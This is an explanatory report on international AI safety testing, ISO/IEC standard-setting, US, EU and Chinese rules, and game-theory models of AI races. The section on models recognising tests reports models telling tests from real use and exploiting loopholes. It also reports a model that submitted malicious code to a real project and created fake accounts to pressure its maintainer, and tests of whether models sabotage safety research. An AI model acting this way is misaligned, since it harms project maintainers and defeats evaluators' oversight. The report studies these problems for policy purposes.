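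In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the association's creation a pivotal moment for how China governs frontier AI, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association as having leading experts but facing obstacles to gaining influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international organisation promoted by Beijing will replace the association as China's main channel for AI safety.

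That hadn't happened by the summer of 2026. On 18 July, the association held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on testing, standards and cooperation for frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Specialists can compare ideas at such meetings, but the joint tests go much further, because staff from different governments read each other's code.

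Chinese experts also advise on Bengio's report, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the British institute keeps the UK in touch with both the United States and China. Foreign institutes can examine the best Chinese models without permission because those models are open-weight. The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, from Zhipu, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

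Western testers can download China's leading models and study them for as long as they like, while Chinese testers can use the leading American models only as customers, if at all. The network also tests models in Mandarin without China's help. Western countries would therefore gain less than China from an exchange of access, so they have less reason to offer one.

### When a model recognises a test

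Everything described so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, which has become doubtful. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If a model gives harmless answers to biological questions because it has recognised the test, its score is a poor guide to how it will answer the public.

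The British institute encountered the problem in 2026 after one of its own hacking tests went wrong. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute later replayed the scenario with several models, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or only better at recognising tests. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less, so recognising a test cannot fully explain what happened.

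In other tests, British researchers had models work as AI research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. A second AI model played the user. When the model under test refused a request or showed that it had recognised the test, the second model could rewind the conversation and try something more convincing. The researchers also counted how often the models recognised the test, but this count could miss cases where a model did so without saying it.

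TNW's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Chinese models have the same problem, and that more capable models have consistently recognised tests more often. Regulators in Beijing therefore have as much reason to worry as those in London or Washington, and both sides could study the problem without revealing anything about weapons.

A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In the network's third exercise, one agent agreed to invent a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number, but warned that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, such as an imitation of the software site GitHub that accepts the same commands as the original.

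Even realistic tests are hard to turn into a shared standard. Institutes in different countries need to use the same questions to compare results, but the more widely they share those questions, the more likely the questions are to end up in developers' training data. The network's guidance suggests keeping questions private, which is easier for one institute than for ten, and harder still if rivals are among them.

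## How a safety practice becomes a technical standard

The AI safety institutes write their testing guidance without China, but American and Chinese experts sit together on SC 42, the AI committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. An American, Wael Diab, chairs it until the end of 2027, and the American standards institute provides its secretariat, according to ISO. A Chinese expert, Ning Sun, leads one of its five working groups. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, each representing a country, and 26 observers. By then the committee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

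### From proposal to publication

If one of these countries proposes a standard for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the ISO/IEC Directives (2026) set out the procedure for handling the proposal.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member submits a first draft or an outline | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with at least five of those in favour offering experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if necessary |
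| Working draft | The experts write the text | Consensus in the working group | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | Members comment, and the committee answers every comment | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry draft | All national members vote and may comment | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
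| Final draft | Members vote on a text that can no longer change technically | The same as for the enquiry draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

If the committee skips no stage, the ballots and comment periods take at least 34 weeks, and longer if a draft fails. Writing and arguing take up most of the rest of a project's time. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though they can grant one extension of up to a year. Even modest projects can need the full 36 months, which is what ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed for an amendment to its standard on AI terminology, due for publication in October 2026. Over much of that period, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete in British tests was doubling every few months.

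Neither the United States nor China has a veto. Each country has one vote, and the count excludes abstentions and votes against that lack technical reasons. If all 49 participating members and no other country voted on an enquiry draft, 13 votes against, just over a quarter, would defeat it. The earlier stages require consensus but not unanimity, so the chair can record an objection and continue. A country that wanted to stop the biological test could therefore slow it down, but it would need about a dozen allies to defeat it. Even if the test were approved, that might not achieve much, because no country has to use it. A test that Washington or Beijing had voted against would probably have little effect on the models that matter most.

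### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tells a buyer

The committee's standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation handles AI. The standard requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign defined roles (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation must also assess and treat risks, consider how its AI systems affect people, keep records, audit itself and correct its failures. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets these requirements. SC 42 published requirements for those auditors in July 2025.

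None of this shows a buyer whether a particular model is safe. If two companies' models gave the same help with a biological weapon, one company might hold its model back because it had set a low limit for such help, while the other released its model because it had set a higher limit. Both could have the certificate, provided that each assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own procedures. ISO and IEC left out specific guidance on management processes so that each organisation could choose methods that suit it. The certificate also belongs to the organisation, so it can stay valid when the organisation replaces a model with a much more capable one.

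It makes sense to write a standard this way because models change faster than committees can write, and a company where nobody is responsible for a dangerous test result will probably handle it badly. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the two could reinforce each other. The frameworks name specific dangerous capabilities, which a general management standard does not, and the standard calls for regular audits. But a company that used both well would still set its own limit.

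### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The EU has the most direct method. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards to support the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials then check whether each standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, list it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, regulators assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method works. Many will find it cheaper to follow the standard.

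Buyers can have a similar effect without any new law. If a health ministry accepts bids only from certified suppliers, a developer must get certified to bid. Large private customers can do the same. But Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out that this works best where a few big customers dominate a market, whereas AI developers sell to almost every industry. The 50 standards experts they interviewed said few organisations were using international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 a partial exception.

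Trade law can spread a standard between countries. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. If SC 42 published a biological test, a government that imposed a different one on imported models might have to justify it. But Article 2.4 lets governments depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and a government worried about biological weapons would have little trouble making that case. Roberts and Ziosi note that national rules diverge in practice. The agreement also applies only to goods, and it is unclear whether a model used over the internet counts as one.

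Countries can also adopt the text of an international standard as their own. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as an Indian standard, and the European standards bodies have adopted it too. Slovenia's national body, SIST (2026), published the European version in May.

### Three systems of rules in late 2026

The EU's standards are late, which Smith's *What happened* attributes to the complexity of the work, the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no international standard yet addressed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier enquiry went well, with drafters dealing with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but a flawed text may be published before the drafters address a country's sound technical objection.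 Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the two bodies adopted one of the main texts, on quality management, on 12 July 2026.

These standards would not contain the biological test anyway, because companies can use them to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). For frontier models the EU relies on the Code of Practice. Its safety chapter names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify its decision to the Commission's AI Office.

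The US federal government has concentrated on hacking. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating companies give the government access to a model that meets the standard for up to 30 days before their first trusted partners receive it. The federation objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, and recommends that federally funded research centres assess the standard independently.

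The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Officials did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026), and the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for key documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials later declined to hand them over (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

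A company may not feel free to refuse a government's voluntary test if that government can also block its product. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that Washington already has a licensing regime in practice, since it has used export controls to decide which models reach the public.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. This non-binding guidance covers loss of control and misuse for biological and other weapons, and proposes ways to grade risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have written a more detailed risk framework for frontier developers, with "red lines" that a model should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. China's compulsory review before release mainly checks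 the content of a model's output, for instance on politics. MacCarthy thinks Beijing could easily adapt this review to safety. He also reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users.

| Question | European Union | United States | China | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover hacking? | Yes, in the Code | Yes, this is what the federal test measures | Yes, in Framework 2.0 | Yes |
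| Do they cover biological weapons and loss of control? | Yes, in the Code | Not in the federal test, but California's law covers both | Yes, in Framework 2.0 | Partly |
| Who sets the limit? | Each developer, subject to the AI Office | The NSA for hacking, and developers for other severe risks | Regulators for content; no public national limit for biological help | No |
| What happens before release? | The developer assesses the model and reports to the AI Office | The developer may give the government early access | Officials review the model, mainly for content | No |
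| Can outsiders read the criteria? | The Code is public, but companies may withhold parts of their own policies | Not for the federal test | Framework 2.0 is public | No |

The three governments agree fairly well on what could go wrong. They disagree on who should decide whether a model is too dangerous, and a technical committee has no authority to settle that question.

### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

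Suppose SC 42 accepts the proposal, and its experts have to turn the sentence "this model gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon" into a standard. The numbers below are invented to show what the experts would have to decide.

They would start with the definition. A novice could be someone with a science degree but no specialist laboratory training, which is close to the lower threshold in Anthropic's framework. For "biological weapon", they could borrow from the Biological Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined. "Serious help" is harder to define. The best approach is probably to measure how much more often novices succeed at a task with the model than without it, because an expert's opinion that an answer looks dangerous is difficult to reproduce in another country.

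Testers have to use stand-in tasks, since they cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. They could start with written problems about planning and laboratory faults, then move to supervised work with harmless organisms that calls for similar skills. Written problems are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model can answer them well and still give poor guidance to someone working in a laboratory. Laboratory work is more realistic but much slower. A sensible draft would use the written problems for every model and require the laboratory trial only for models that score well on them. Testers would still be assuming that success on the stand-in tasks predicts success at making a weapon, which they cannot safely check.

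The experts would also have to specify how hard testers try to draw out the ability. In the institutes' first joint test, different instructions alone produced a gap of 9.4 points. The draft could require a specialist team, a set number of hours, the tools an attacker would have, and a version of the model without safeguards. For an open-weight model it should also require some retraining, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them to remove a refusal. Chinese developers might complain that their open models would fail while a closed American model with similar knowledge got credit for its safeguards. They would have a point that the requirement burdens them more, but the risks do differ, because a company that keeps the weights can maintain its safeguards.

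What the test measures depends on what the comparison group may use. If the group has only internet search, the test measures everything that AI adds, but if it may also use last year's AI models, the test measures only what the new model adds. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and four successive models each raise novices' success rate by 5 points over the one before. Each would pass when compared with the previous model, although together they would raise the rate by 20 points. The draft should therefore compare every model with internet search without AI, even though fewer and fewer people will work that way.

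Next comes the threshold. Say 100 novices try the task with the model and 22 succeed, while 10 out of 100 succeed without it. The measured rise is 12 points. With *n* people in each group and success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

which here is about 10 points. The true rise could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 22 points. If the limit is 15, a government that goes by the measured rise would allow the release. A government that makes the developer show that the rise is below 15 would block it, on the same data. Halving the margin would take four times as many volunteers. More data would narrow the dispute, but someone must still decide who gets the benefit of the doubt, and at Bletchley some participants already wanted to presume that a model was dangerous until proven safe.

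Rivals could agree on all of this, perhaps by letting each government set its own limit, but they would disagree over who runs the test. The tester needs access to a leading model without its safeguards and sees its most dangerous answers. Washington would be unlikely to give a Chinese laboratory that access when it keeps even its hacking test classified. Chinese authorities have told people to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance, according to MacCarthy, so they are unlikely to trust an American laboratory with Chinese models. If each country tested only its own models, each would have to take the other's word for the results.

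The questions would also have to stay secret, which makes the break harder to repair. The US standards agency already grades models on data that only it holds (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). A partial solution would be to publish the method and a set of harmless practice questions. Both countries could run these on the same open-weight model and compare scores, then use their own secret questions for the real test. The directives help a little, since the time laboratories spend comparing results does not count towards the 36-month limit. Matching scores would show that both sides can measure in the same way, but not that either would report a bad result honestly.

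### Standardise now or wait?

Those who want standards set early worry that countries and companies are settling into incompatible methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* argues that the variety of methods companies use has encouraged experimentation but made it hard to see the overall risk or compare developers. Sun Chenghao, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, wants China and the United States to promote ways of grading and assessing risk that more countries could accept. Each year of delay makes agreement harder, because regulators write their own methods into law and companies build their testing around them.

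Roberts and Ziosi think formal standards bodies should handle well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical details to newer organisations that can work faster, with formal links between the two. One of their interviewees complained that some standards-makers see every problem as a job for ISO. Their case study is bias in language models, where countries disagree about what fairness means, and they do not claim that the case applies everywhere. Countries can agree more easily about biological weapons, since no government wants a novice to have one. But the science of measuring how much a model would help a novice build one is young, and a bad test written into law could give false comfort for years.

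In practice, SC 42 is mostly waiting. In the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), one working group listed criteria and a method for evaluating trustworthy AI systems among its ideas, but neither is among the examples the group gave a year later. The committee has started a series of standards on testing AI, but it expects to take at least five years to cover systems that keep learning in use. Ning Sun's group also puts a "potential AGI related topic" at least five years away.

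The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some parts of a standard are ready before others. A committee could already agree on terms, on what testers must record about their instructions and tools, and on how they report uncertainty, and leave the limit for later. When members cannot settle every technical issue in time, ISO and IEC let them publish an intermediate document, called a Technical Specification, while they work toward a full standard. The safety institutes could supply much of the content, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed, but Chinese experts would then be voting on methods that their country did not help develop.

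### A certificate that covers Chinese open-weight models

MacCarthy's more ambitious proposal, published in July 2026, would have a neutral technical body write standards for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against the standards before release and certify those that passed. The United States would require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that a foreign open-weight model was certified before hosting it. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

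He presents this as an alternative to the mutual bans he otherwise expects. A ban would be expensive for American companies. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and Airbnb reportedly uses an Alibaba model for customer service. A certificate would let such companies keep using Chinese models that passed. Auditors would not need the Chinese developer's cooperation to test a model, since the weights are public.

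The scheme's weak point is that it relies on hosts for enforcement. It would work well for Airbnb, which has lawyers and uses established suppliers, but someone trying to make a biological weapon could download the same model from a site outside the United States or get a copy from another user. People can also retrain an open-weight model after it passes the audit, so auditors would need a rule for how much change makes it a new model. The scheme would therefore protect honest businesses better than it protects the public from the rare user who could do the most harm. China could partly fix this by requiring the certificate before its own developers publish, so Washington has a strong reason to want Beijing's help writing the standards.

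That would be difficult under a purely American certificate. Beijing would see a US agency deciding which Chinese products may be sold, using criteria that might be as secret as the NSA's. SC 42 is closer to the neutral body MacCarthy has in mind, because both countries already vote there, but it works slowly and has not begun to write a biological test. Auditors could start sooner with a provisional method reviewed by experts from both countries, and apply it equally to American and Chinese models. They would still need someone to set the limit on how much help a model may give.

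## Why rival powers have reason to refuse or evade an agreement

Even if auditors had a test for biological risk and someone had set the limit, each government would still have to decide whether to accept the rule, and then whether to obey it when a rival might not. Game theorists study choices like these, in which the best move depends on what others do. Their models leave out most of politics, but they help distinguish between agreements that each side would gain by breaking and agreements that fail only because neither side trusts the other.

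### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. Promising to stay silent doesn't solve the problem, because each gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it.

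The assurance game, or stag hunt, is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag as long as the other will help, so neither has a reason to break an agreement to hunt it. But a hunter who doubts that the other will help will go after a rabbit instead, so two hunters who both want the stag may never try for it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out which game applies to AI. In their model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The first to succeed receives V₁ and the other V₂. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of coming first, which is less than half. If either accelerates,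 both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(V₁ − V₂) > *c*

and a stag hunt when *c* is the larger. The left side is what a country gains by speeding up while its rival does not. For illustration, if V₁ is 10, V₂ is 2 and *x* is 0.3, that gain is 1.6.

| This country | Its rival | This country's payoff if *c* = 1 | This country's payoff if *c* = 3 |
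|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When the harm from the danger is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both went slowly. When the harm is 3, each country does best by matching its rival, so it should go slowly only if it thinks there is at least a 53% chance that the rival will too.

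A government in a prisoner's dilemma must believe that coming first is worth much more than coming second, and that haste adds little danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that these beliefs are consistent. They argue that if advanced AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises the risk of losing control of it and of war between great powers. They conclude that the countries face a "trust dilemma", similar to a stag hunt.

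This can hold even if the danger is not very likely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares being the only one to build a superintelligence with nobody building one. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make stopping the better choice, provided the rival stops too. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect this figure, but it does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will stop before it stops itself. Getting that assurance is usually the harder problem.

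Different parts of AI policy can also give rivals different incentives. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theory scenarios, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and adopting safe practices as stag hunts. It treats setting standards as a coordination problem, in which both sides want a common standard but each may prefer its own. This may help explain why American and Chinese experts can work together on ISO's AI committee while their governments compete.

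### The race to the precipice

Abraham and colleagues fix the added danger in advance, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose how much to risk. In the paper's model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

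A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losers of a safe race get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
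| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has to take larger risks to have a chance of winning. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

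In this example, the race becomes more dangerous when capabilities are public. The leader sets its safety level according to its lead over the second team, so it drops its precautions when it sees a rival close behind. If this were the only effect of disclosure, governments should hesitate to make companies reveal what their models can do.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the best model gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can stably keep pace with safety research but cannot stably race forever. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

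If firms can hide new models for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then lasts only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough.

The two results differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't punish a rival that cheats. Governments and companies choose repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's later model is the better guide to an agreement. They wrote it about profit-seeking firms, but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

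### When several states have to comply

Most of these models have two players, while a multipolar agreement has more. Suppose *n* states sign one. A state that complies gains *B* if all the others comply, and loses *L* if even one does not, because it has held back its own models for nothing. A state that evades gets 0. Each of the others complies with probability *q*, independently of the rest, so they all comply with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. Complying therefore pays when

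*q*ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ *L*/(*B* + *L*)

If *B* is 6 and *L* is 4, a state has reason to comply only if the chance that all the others will comply is at least 0.4. Suppose each state is 80% likely to comply. With five states, the chance that the other four all comply is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and the agreement just holds. With six, it falls to 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and each state does better by evading, because there is one more state that might cheat, even though none has become less trustworthy. The 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments come from six countries. If all 28 countries at Bletchley had to comply, each would need to be about 97% likely to do so.

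Governments watch each other and allies tend to move together, which the assumption of independence leaves out. If the other five states always made the same choice, the chance that all of them complied would be 0.8, not 0.33, so an agreement between two solid blocs could be easier to keep than one among six separate states. But 0.33 could also be too high, because some governments may be more tempted to cheat when they expect the rest to comply, since a lead is then worth more.

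The example also treats every state as equally able to ruin the agreement, although most have no frontier developer. Diplomats could therefore keep the group that must comply small and let other states join without making the agreement depend on them.

### What the governments seem to believe

Donald Trump's public statements suggest that he thinks the prize for winning the AI race is very large and the danger small, and both beliefs favour racing. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were warning about "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

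He may prefer a race to a halt by everyone, a situation game theorists call deadlock. He has given little sign of wanting mutual restraint, which both players in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer if they could get it. Better inspections could make an agreement workable in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but they would not help with a government that does not want one.

Beijing sounds more willing to accept an agreement. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This apparent openness may be sincere, but a country that is behind also gains from any rule that slows the leader, so it is weak evidence of what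 China would accept for itself.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, would expect the leading country to be more willing to halt than the follower. Their model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and allows for a gap in capability between the countries. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, a mutual halt is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A country would stop alone only if losing control were about nine times as bad. Both thresholds are lower for a leader, which has room to slow down, while a follower may be tempted to overtake it.

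In September 2026 the leading power was the one refusing. The simplest explanation is that a government's decision depends on how dangerous it believes AI to be, and Trump has compared the warnings to a hoax. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, but part of their evidence is the Bletchley summit and the founding of the safety institutes, which both came before governments began avoiding the word "safety".

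### Other reasons to refuse

A government may turn down an agreement that would benefit it if a rival would benefit more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Trump gave a clear example after his September summit with Xi Jinping when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026, originally an Al Jazeera report). Someone who thinks this way would count shared safety research as a loss if it helped Chinese developers catch up, even if it prevented accidents in both countries.

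Military use makes this concern stronger, because the same model can defend a hospital's network or attack an enemy's. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A government that thinks of AI as the next atomic bomb will be reluctant to let others limit it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals can disagree widely about who is ahead, and each may think it would win a war.

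Military rivals can still reach some understandings. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), neither made this restraint conditional on the other's. Each leader was promising something he already thought wise, so we can infer little from this example about rules that would require either side to give up an advantage.

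China and the United States also use the word "safety" differently. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In China's compulsory reviews, the term mostly concerns content, while American specialists usually mean weapons, hacking and loss of control. At a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Better-matched delegations would help, but the two sides could still agree on a text and interpret its requirements differently.

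Each side also suspects that the other wants safety rules to hold it back. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. Trump said that those who want to slow AI down want to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

Chinese officials can find support for their suspicion in American writing. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants talks to produce agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", with only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict its open-weight models as a backdoor attack on its competitiveness. Beijing could raise the same objection to the biological rule, which would be strictest on such models. American export controls on chips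 deepen the suspicion.

Domestic politics is less predictable. In late September, Trump said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Superville and Tang write that he has also kept supporting data centres while candidates in both parties avoid them. But the heads of several of those companies had just called for a slowdown, and some lawmakers agreed. In a Pew survey in February 2026, cited in the LessWrong post, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

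So the refusal reflects this president's views more than a settled American consensus, and a successor might accept what he rejects. But Beijing has to consider that a later president could also withdraw from an agreement. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model misses the short-term contests within each country because it treats each country as a single player.

### Reasons to cooperate anyway

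Rival powers can share some fears. Neither the US nor China benefits if a terrorist group makes a biological weapon. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would discuss practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that such talks were continuing even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

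The prisoner's dilemma describes this kind of misuse poorly. A company that stops its model from helping novices with pathogens gives up little that an army would want, so the gain from cheating is small, while the shared danger is large. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Following the rule would still take money and time, and a developer could hope that others would pay for it.

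Repeated dealing can also make cheating less attractive. If two countries expect to meet again and again, each can threaten to abandon restraint for good once the other breaks its word. Abraham and colleagues add a complication that ordinary repeated games lack, which is that the game may end when someone builds AGI. If going slowly and going fast bring the same returns in the meantime, their condition for restraint simplifies to

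*c* > (chance that AGI arrives this round) × (0.5 − *x*)(V₁ − V₂)

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the danger was a loss of 1 and the gain from jumping ahead was 1.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the expected gain from cheating is only 0.16, so restraint holds. If the chance is 70%, the expected gain is 1.12, which exceeds the loss, and restraint fails because a cheat will probably win before anyone can punish it. A round lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice and respond, so quicker detection strengthens an agreement. An agreement is harder to sustain when the powers expect AGI soon, which is a reason to negotiate early.

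Rivals could also start with work that reveals little of value to the other side. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined whether cooperation in each of four research areas would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | What rivals might work on | What could go wrong | How hard it is |
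|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or one side builds in a way to fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or good practice for safety frameworks | Governments shape the rules to favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing power for safety research | A rival uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it | Harder |
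| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities | Tests for biological or other weapons reveal sensitive information | Harder |

Cooperating on verification and protocols is easier because the partners can mostly use what both already know. In the early 1960s, during a more dangerous rivalry, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. It wanted to prevent accidental Soviet explosions, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about American weapons. American and Chinese scientists already write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries.

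Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas. This is a serious gap for the biological rule because it depends on an evaluation, which is in the harder half of the table. The two countries could more easily agree on how to record a test, or which failures to report to each other, than on the test's questions.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid bargaining altogether. They want experts from both governments to exchange methods regularly, and each country then to act in parallel for its own reasons. This plan is much easier to start because neither country has to trust the other's promises. But it can only produce precautions that each country would take whatever the other did, so it would not solve the cases where both would like to slow down and neither dares to go first.

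### Is no agreement better than a bad one?

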